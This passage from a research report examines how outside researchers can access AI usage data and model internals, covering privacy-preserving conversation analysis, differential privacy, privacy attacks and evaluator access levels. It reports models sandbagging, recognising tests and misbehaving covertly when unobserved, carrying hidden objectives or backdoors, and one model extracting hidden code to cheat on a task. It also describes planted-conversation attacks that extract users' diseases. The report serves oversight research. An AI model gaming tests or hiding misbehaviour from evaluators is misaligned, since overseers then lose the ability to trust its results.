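5. **Descriptions.** Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary. It then rates the summary for privacy, and the system removes any cluster that fails.
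6. **Human review.** In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it.

Claude might summarise the message from Ruth Penhallow, the invented island vet, as a question about whether someone could lose a professional licence for taking medicine from work. The summary might then join a few hundred others in a cluster called "Questions about professional discipline". Researchers would see that title, the size of the cluster and how its members scored on the other questions, but not the ferry accident.

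Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the computing for 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, although a study with many questions costs more.

Anthropic also runs a second version for its own safety staff. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can link its results back to individual accounts, and only a small number of them may see those results. This version has no minimum cluster sizes, whereas the only version outside researchers get hides rare events. Anthropic has used the staff version to find and ban networks of automated accounts, including one producing spam for search engines.

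### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic started working with the three teams in February 2026 and published their early results in August. All the conversations dated from April and May and came from consumer accounts.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people work with AI | How people feel while using it | How much time coding agents save |
| Sample | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
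| Clusters redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Conversations in those clusters | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
| Status in early December | Full paper published | Write-up unfinished | Write-up unfinished |

Each team proposed questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them in a form the system could run. The teams then tried the questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, and could revise them once more. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each study on real Claude conversations and checked the output by hand. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up.

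The redactions were small and sensible. Anthropic shared most clusters that described misuse of Claude, but removed details of how users had bypassed its safeguards. It told the teams which clusters it had changed and why.

**Stanford.** In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 56% of the Claude conversations that contained a task involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or could do significant damage if it went wrong. The user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. About half contained some "friction", such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and users tried to fix the problem in 79% of those.

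In a Stanford result that bears directly on safety, people reworked Claude's output more as the stakes rose, except in the highest-stakes conversations. There, the share who mainly reworked it fell from 60% to 52%, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight weakens where it matters most. Another possible explanation is that people facing a lawsuit, for example, sensibly want to understand the advice before they change anything.

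In the early Oxford results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. It is unclear which caused which, since a friendly user may draw out a friendly reply. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation from the same text, so some of the correlation could come from how it judges.

METR's preliminary findings suggest that newer models save users considerably more time than older ones. The study compares how long a task actually took with Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. METR found that such estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The new study included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data, and they may not be typical programmers.

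Anthropic paid for the computing and calls the pilot slow and resource-intensive, but gives no figures for staff time. Since the computing is cheap, staff time probably made up most of the cost. Anthropic has not announced a wider programme and has so far only invited interested researchers to fill in a form.

### Who decided what the teams could study

Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted to tolerate the problems of a pilot. That is a reasonable way to start, but the result is little evidence of how the company would treat a stranger or a critic.

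The agreements let the teams publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only to protect user privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out information that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. It asked the teams to correct some descriptions of its method. Its Societal Impacts team also had the final say on what data to share, so the teams' independence depended partly on the goodwill of the people they worked with.

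Anthropic's own researchers can do more with the same tool. They revise their questions repeatedly over several weeks, while each outside team had one run on real data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which overlaps with METR's project, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions over seven months. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) used a system that samples conversations every day, and linked users' survey answers to their use of Claude.

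That link would be valuable to safety researchers. If Anthropic can connect people's use of Claude to their expectations about their jobs, it could presumably connect that use to a loneliness questionnaire. The Center for Humane Technology has asked for this kind of link, but the pilot did not include one.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used a different method. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, and David Deming, a Harvard economist, was a co-author. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) summarises the method. Software first removes personal information from the chats. Five language-model classifiers then sort the chats into predefined categories, up to 333 per classifier, and OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users.

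Fixed categories are easier to compare over time than clusters, and they leave less room for private details because the model can't write free text about a group. But they can't reveal a kind of use that nobody thought to list. A co-author from outside the company can learn what data exists and help shape the study, but only if the company wants to write a paper with them. Anthropic's pilot gave outsiders more independence, since they wrote their own questions and signed their own conclusions.

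### When the categories are wrong

Every number in these studies depends on how a model interprets conversations, and small changes in a question can change that interpretation. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly phrased question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the originals. It removed all results for one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

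Testing on WildChat has limited value. Its users use chatbots for casual and creative purposes more than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on Claude conversations.

The Stanford team's tests were also small. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the team rewrote the model's instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Even on ten fresh conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%, and this score is weaker evidence because the team had used the same ten conversations to improve the instructions. The team also ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, but that test checked whether the answers varied enough to be useful, not whether they were correct.

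A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will answer even when the conversation contains no evidence. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is stationary. Similarly, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault every time, and ordinary conversations will look like failures. Researchers can avoid much of this by offering "nothing notable" as an answer.

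Cluster names can overstate harms because the naming instructions slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. This helps a safety team looking for problems, but it can turn ordinary legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats into "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore warns against using cluster names or sizes to measure how common a harm is, and recommends multiple-choice questions instead.

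Even a good multiple-choice question can make a rare harm look much more common than it is. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows a user becoming dependent on the chatbot, and Claude correctly flags 95% of those conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, it would flag about 240 real cases and 2,500 false ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would show the harm. A researcher who saw only the total would report a rate of 1.1% when the true rate was 0.1%.

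Readers also need to know which conversations a percentage leaves out. Anthropic's announcement says that people delegated consequential tasks in "over half of Claude conversations". But Stanford's 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Shao and colleagues report that Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations they assessed, or about 47% of the full sample.

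The published accuracy figures don't settle these doubts. When Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, the system put 94% of them in the right broad category. The figure fell to 84% for a similar set on harmful topics. These tests measured how well the system identified topics, and Anthropic says nobody should cite them to support judgements about a user's emotions or the model's behaviour, which safety researchers usually care about.

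Anthropic's privacy rules prevented anyone from checking the pilot's labels against transcripts. Such checks are possible in principle. In 2024, Anthropic's reviewers read 200 conversations to check Claude's summaries, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR could check a sample of 100 messages by hand to see whether its software had correctly identified text typed by a person.

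A scheme could copy Sentinel's chart reviews. An independent checker would read 400 randomly chosen conversations inside a controlled environment and compare each with the model's answer. That would measure the error rate to within five percentage points. For a rare harm, the checker should also read a few hundred flagged conversations, since the random 400 might contain none. Because the checker would be reading private chats, the scheme would need users' consent or another legal basis. But letting one trusted reader see a few hundred conversations is a modest intrusion if it shows whether a finding about 250,000 of them is true.

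### Attempts to get private facts out

Before Anthropic published the pilot's data, the Imperial College London team had two weeks to find any of the four failures in the company's threat model: linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about them, learning such a fact about a small group, and exposing an organisation's private activities. The team identified no users and found none of the four failures.

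It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and to make descriptions less likely to copy such phrases.

The audit is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify anyone from the published clusters. It did not test attacks that plant conversations in the data beforehand. Annamalai and colleagues tried this on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and some symptoms, and wanted to learn their disease.

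| Models running the system | Chats in the dataset | Symptoms known | Targets whose disease the attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

The attacker named a disease only when the published summary revealed one, and was nearly always right. Annamalai and colleagues gave the automated privacy check 163 summaries that had leaked a disease, and it flagged none. More than half received the best possible score, often because the check found no names or addresses. Masking software makes the same mistake when it overlooks "the only vet".

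The 65% in the paper's summary overstates the danger to Claude's users, because it comes from models that Anthropic never designed the system's instructions for. The experiment also used older Claude models and far fewer chats than the pilot. One of the three authors, Peter Kairouz of Google Research, also helped create a competing system with formal privacy guarantees. That doesn't undermine the results, but it is relevant to the paper's recommendation of such guarantees.

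Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to end up in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a dishonest researcher, or someone they know, could learn the study's design in advance, and that a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

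Random sampling is Anthropic's best argument. If a study takes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample has to create about 49,000. Even then, the target's conversation has only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. This protection weakens when a study concentrates on a small group. A researcher studying suicidal crises might ask for most of the relevant conversations from one month, which would make both the target's conversation and the planted ones much more likely to appear. Such studies need higher minimums, a limit on how many conversations one account can contribute, and strict secrecy about dates until sampling ends.

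### Subtraction and added noise

Here too, readers can use subtraction to get around minimum sizes. Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations and Claude rated the user's frustration in each as low, medium or high. The published table lists 70% as low and 29% as medium, and omits the high category because it is too small. The listed categories total 99%, so exactly one conversation was rated high.

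Anthropic gives this example and does not treat it as a privacy harm unless it exposes an identifiable person or group. That seems right when the hidden category is frustration. But if the cluster were about disciplinary hearings for vets and the hidden category were suicidal thoughts, a colleague might guess whose conversation it was. Rounding to the nearest 5% would prevent this particular subtraction, because the table would then show 70% and 30%.

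Rounding protects only against calculations that someone has thought of. **Differential privacy** limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever else they know and however they combine the results. It works by adding random noise. In the definition used by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a method M satisfies differential privacy at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of outputs E:

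Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

At an epsilon of 1, adding or removing one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy and requires more noise. Many systems, including Urania, also allow a small extra term, delta, for very unlikely exceptions.

For a simple count, the usual choice is noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is k/ε, where k is the largest amount by which one person can change the count, and its standard deviation is √2 × k/ε. At an epsilon of 1, this gives:

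| Most conversations one user can add | Standard deviation of the noise | Range that contains 95% of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −3 to +3 |
| 20 | 28 | −60 to +60 |

Even the larger noise makes little difference to a count of 5,000 conversations, but it makes a count of 40 useless. The noise also grows with the number of questions, because each answer reveals a little more. If a study divides a total epsilon of 1 equally between ten separate counts, each gets an epsilon of 0.1, and the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1.4 to 14 even if each user adds only one conversation.

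### What formal privacy costs

Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds noise when forming clusters, measuring their size and selecting keywords from a fixed list. The model then writes each summary from the keywords alone, so it can't repeat a detail from someone's chat.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. At their weakest privacy setting, with a total epsilon of about 17, it covered 72% of the topics found by a version of Clio without formal guarantees. At their strongest setting, an epsilon of about 5, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model asked to compare the summaries still preferred the private ones in most cases. A researcher could therefore receive well-written summaries without knowing how many topics were missing.

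A formal guarantee also weakens as its epsilon grows. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at an epsilon of 50. The attacker's answers were still always correct when the system ran on Qwen, and 58% to 71% were correct with the other three model families. At an epsilon of 25, 15% to 51% were correct, depending on the model. Even an epsilon of 25 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 72 billion, so any protection users had came almost entirely from the practical effect of the noise rather than the guarantee.

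Google has since used Urania with much stronger privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied how people create images with Gemini by analysing 2.1 million conversations at a total epsilon of no more than 0.04. Random sampling helps to keep epsilon low, because an attacker can't be sure that any given conversation was in the data. The study could still report how often people ask to change the lighting or position of objects, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different kinds of request. The study shows that the method can work on a large scale, but all its authors work at Google, so it gives outsiders no access.

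The privacy guarantee in both Google papers covers a single conversation, but many users have dozens. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, the effective epsilon is up to 20 times higher. That would be up to 0.8 in the Gemini study, which is still strong protection, but up to 20 in a study with an epsilon of 1, which is almost no protection.

The existing methods are also poorly suited to questions about how two attributes relate. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five formally private methods, explains that earlier work mostly releases a separate set of counts for each attribute. A safety researcher could then learn how many conversations are very long and how many mention self-harm, but not whether these are the same conversations.

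For research on harm that builds up over months, a scheme could count users instead of conversations. Software would give each person's history a single rating, such as whether their dependence on the chatbot had grown. Each user would then add at most one to the total, however often they used the chatbot, so at an epsilon of 1 the standard deviation of the noise would again be 1.4.

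## Giving evaluators access to model internals

To find out whether a model conceals something it represents internally, an evaluator usually has to examine the model's internals, because counts of conversations cannot show this. That access puts the company's most valuable property at risk, and sometimes its users' privacy.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model is deliberately failing a test of hacking skill, which would make it look safer to release than it is. Researchers call this **sandbagging**. Each kind of access allows a different check:

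| Access | What the evaluator can do | A test for sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the raw reasoning | Present the same task as a safety test and as routine work, and compare the scores |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | Check how often the correct answer came a close second |
| Activations | Read the values that the model computes for one input | Train a probe to detect when the model represents a task as a test, and see whether it scores worse on those tasks |
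| Gradients | Calculate how small changes to the input or weights would change the output | Find out whether the words that most influenced a wrong answer were the ones that marked the task as a test |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Train it briefly on a few correct solutions; a big jump on other tasks suggests that it already had the skill |

Each check has innocent explanations to rule out. The brief training, for instance, might only have taught the model how to format its answers.

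Token probabilities also reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. If a model has a 1% chance of starting its reply with a particular word, an evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 1,500 samples to measure that chance to within half a percentage point, while one who sees token probabilities needs a single query.

Evaluators can read activations and also change them, a technique called **steering**. They could weaken the pattern that represents "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves differently. Steering gives better evidence of what causes the behaviour than a probe, which finds only a correlation.

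Outputs alone can still expose serious problems. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a programming interface (API), with access to the raw reasoning and to a version with fewer safeguards. Without needing activations, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

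### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not say what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three access levels (AL) to fill this gap. Besides access to the model itself, each level covers what the company tells evaluators and how much time they have.

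| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs and raw reasoning; versions from different stages of training; a version without refusals | AL1, plus token probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | AL2, plus activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards any objective |
| Information | System prompt, outline of the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | AL1, plus detailed methods of internal tests | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
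| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

The team matched the levels to the Code's three standards using its own interpretation, and it expects the levels to change as practice changes. It considers AL1 the minimum under the Code and thinks companies could already offer AL2 safely. Evaluators have often had much less time than either level requires. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

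Information about a model can't always make up for shallow access to it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outputs, even with the full training data.

Evaluators get activations only at AL3, so an evaluator with AL2 could retrain the model but not run a probe on it. This may be the wrong order, since activations seem particularly useful for detecting lies.

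### How much deeper access helps

Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, the probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

In the first audit, which tested fairness, the probe used 4 to 100 queries to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. Deeper access to the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. Deeper access helps little here because the gap is a property of the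 outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model favours one group should therefore ask for more queries before asking for internals.

The second audit looked for cheating by the developer. The probe sent a query to one of 1,500 small models, but a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer without looking suspicious. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1.

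The probe scored about 0.5 when it had only the model's yes-or-no answer, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model and a larger probe rarely helped, so neither could replace access.

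Lie detection is the most relevant of the three to AI safety. The team used four language models with downloadable weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters. Instructions that the probe couldn't see told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The average scores, on the same scale, were roughly:

| What the auditor can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
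| No internal layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral's model but only 0.08 on Google's Gemma, where the text alone already gave 0.91. Mistral's model was also the only one on which deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for having no layers.

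This suggests a useful compromise in which a company shares only one late layer, although the probes mostly learned to detect one kind of lie. When the team tested them on other kinds, such as a model claiming not to know something because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually lowered these scores slightly, and deeper access sometimes did too, plausibly because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. A near-perfect score in an audit report would therefore be weak evidence that the probe could catch a model lying for reasons of its own.

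The experiments have other limits. Two of the three audits used tiny models, and none tested what an auditor could do with gradients, fine-tuning or the weights themselves. An auditor with a better method might also learn more from the same access.

Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, but a team with only API access did not. The game is closer to real auditing than a trained probe is. But because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison can't show which made the difference.

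### The case for access and the case against

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for such access on the grounds that models can recognise tests. Apollo and OpenAI ran an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, which sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When they removed these passages, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted similar passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary access doesn't allow.

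A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic studied its Mythos Preview model with probes and a tool that translates activations into words. The company found unspoken signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for signs in the written reasoning.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to at least activations, raw reasoning, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outsiders should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo does this kind of evaluation for a living, so it would benefit from the change. The parity rule is still persuasive, because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. If Anthropic needs to steer its own models before it can trust its test results, an outsider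 checking those results probably needs to steer them too.

Companies mostly cite trade secrets and privacy. Charnock and colleagues add several more specific worries:

- Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design.
- An evaluator's notes on how to get round a safeguard would help attackers if they leaked.
- People who test models for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to.
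- Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.
- The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing something the company never releases.

Most of these objections can be met by changing how evaluators work. Testing several versions during development would help with the last one.

### Which access carries which risk

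The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on these security problems with support from Google. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the risks into seven categories and rate each one for different types of access. These are their ratings for four of the types:

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data |
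|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone gets a working copy | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Model manipulation: someone alters the model | – | – | High | Medium |
| Safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure: sensitive material leaks by mistake | Low | High | Medium | High |
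| Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence: access continues after it should have ended | Medium | – | High | – |

The full matrix also covers system settings, test results, connected tools and computing infrastructure. It treats "weaponisation", meaning the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the seven risks.

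Safety bypass is rated a high risk even for plain queries, which any paying customer can send. Letting a few vetted evaluators send them to a public model adds very little to that risk, but this doesn't hold for an unreleased model or one with fewer safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals riskier overall than reading them. This is another reason to question the order of the access levels, which allow fine-tuning before access to activations. The matrix also groups activations and weights under "reading internals", although they carry very different risks. Receiving one layer's activations for a few thousand prompts does not give someone the model, as copying the weights does.

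The ratings are expert judgements from three workshops and further consultations, and the taskforce calls them indicative. Few companies disclose such incidents, so there is little data to check the ratings against. Google has a stake in the subject, and staff from leading AI companies took part, but the paper argues for making access safe rather than restricting it further.

One of its examples closely resembles UK Biobank's old practice of letting researchers download data. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta had no way to get the files back.

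### Why weights can expose users

A model's weights can also contain traces of its training text. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Goyal and colleagues cite 2026 research that extracted books from commercial models, and note that API access alone can be enough to extract training data.

If a company trains a model on its users' conversations, the weights could therefore retain some passages. An ordinary chat is probably at less risk than a well-known book, which may appear in the training data many times. But a person with the weights can try to extract text as many times as they like, without the company's filters or monitoring. Fine-tuning may also weaken the training that discourages a model from repeating such text.

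White-box access raises consent issues as well as security ones, because deleting a user's chats from the logs when they withdraw from research doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Before offering this access, a company could plant invented personal details among the chats it trains on, then test whether anyone can extract them from the model. If so, evaluators should use a version trained without users' chats where the research question allows it.

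### Four ways to grant access

Evaluators can work with internals without receiving a copy of the model. The four main methods differ in what each side can verify:

| Method | What it proves, and to whom | What people must still trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | The company knows that it hasn't handed over the weights; the evaluator gets no proof | The company, to run the right model and return the real values | Companies have offered token probabilities and fine-tuning, but rarely activations |
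| On-site work | Evaluators can compare the company's claims with its records and staff; the public gets only their report | The company, to show everything relevant; the evaluators, to keep its secrets | First large pilots agreed in November 2026 |
| Secure enclave | Each side can check what software is running before it loads its secrets | The chip maker and the software inside the enclave | Usable for small models, difficult for the largest |
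| Attested audit | Anyone can check that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test | The chip maker and the people who wrote the test | Research prototype |

**Research APIs.** In this design, the company runs the model on its own servers and returns whichever internal values the researcher may see. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published studies and interviewed researchers to find out what such a service should offer. They recommended:

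- information about the model and its training data
- the scores behind each output word, and a choice of sampling methods
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in size or training.

Researchers need stable model versions because a company can otherwise ruin a study by replacing the model halfway through. Bucknall and Trager left activations out of this core list, but they found that researchers who study how models work internally often need to read and change activations. They thought this access could become essential if the methods matured.

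An API could also accept an evaluator's probe, run it on the activations and return only a score. This is close to how Sentinel works, and it would reveal less about the model than sending out raw activations. But evaluators would still have to trust that the scores came from the model customers use. A dishonest company could switch models or responses, as in the second audit that Goyal and colleagues simulated.

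**On-site work.** In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment of models, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI |
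|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether it would notice |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using saved versions of the model |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. It is too early to judge the results.

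Goodfire's part is an advance, because in January Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

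On-site evaluators can study a model before it is finished, which matters because some problems arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught OpenAI's July incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that on-site work allows deeper access under stronger security controls. But the company controls the building, the computers and much of what the evaluators may publish.

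A secure enclave is an isolated section of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A company could load its model and an evaluator could load confidential test questions, and neither would see the other's material. Keeping the questions secret stops the company from training its model to pass the test. Before loading anything, each side can check what software the enclave is running by requesting a signed statement from the chip.

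Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. Researchers have also found several ways to attack the chips, and a company that puts its best model in an enclave on someone else's computer runs the risk that someone will find another.

**Attested audits.** Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to produce a test result that outsiders can verify. The process works like this:

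1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a statement of what software it is running.
3. The company uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a record that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log.
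6. If the company later serves customers from an enclave, they can check that their replies come from the model that took the test.

The last step prevents a company from testing a safe model and selling a different one. The signed record would also reveal a switched response without anyone inspecting the model's internal layers.

The prototype is a long way from testing a leading model. It ran a small Llama model, which the team had to compress to fit into the enclave:

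| | Enclave | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Most of the slowdown came from running the model on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as low as fivefold on suitable graphics chips. In 2025, however, such chips could not yet share one protected model, and the largest models need many chips.

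The prototype ran only standard tests of outputs. An auditor's code could in principle also read activations inside the enclave and release a single score, which would give the auditor a white-box result without exposing the model. But attestation doesn't show that the test itself is sound, so a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would still receive a valid certificate.

### What carries over from biobanks

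Biobank-style vetting is easy to apply to evaluators, but a company sharing model internals also needs to know which of its competitors an evaluator works for and how secure the evaluator's systems are. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, and using hardware keys and logins that expire automatically.

The controlled environment works at least as well for weights as for health records, because a limit on exports is much more effective for such large files. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At an export limit of ten megabytes a day, copying it would take about 38 years.

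Size limits don't protect small secrets, such as a page describing how the company trained the model. Checkers therefore have to read the outputs, as they do with text from chat logs, and also judge whether an output would help someone copy the model or defeat its safeguards. This takes more technical knowledge and gives the company more room to make excuses for withholding an output, so the company shouldn't be the only one to decide.

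Biobank consent has no real equivalent for model internals. The people with the most at stake are those whose text trained the model and those it could harm, and none of them signed a form that limits research. Something else has to set the purposes and limits of that research, preferably a law, because otherwise the company would set them itself.

Ownership is also more concentrated than with biobanks, because only one company has any given closed model. If that company refuses access, research on the model can't go ahead, and if it ends access after one study, other researchers can't check the findings. In medicine, a researcher turned down by one biobank can sometimes use another, and other scientists can repeat a study on a different group of volunteers.

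Because the weights are strategically valuable, companies and governments will probably give access to only a few evaluators from a few countries. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups among the likely attackers for every deliberate risk in their taxonomy. The evaluators who get access could still publish their methods and try them on models with downloadable weights, so that researchers elsewhere can at least find out whether the methods work.

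## Choosing between designs: one study worked through

Suppose an outside team wants to know how often an assistant responds harmfully to users in crisis, and whether this gets worse over repeated sessions with the same person. The study and its rates are invented.

Companies already publish figures that such a study could check. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and judged that Claude Opus 4.5 handled 86% of them appropriately and Sonnet 4.5 78%, compared with 56% for an earlier model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that OpenAI's models stayed reliable more than 95% of the time in a set of difficult long conversations.

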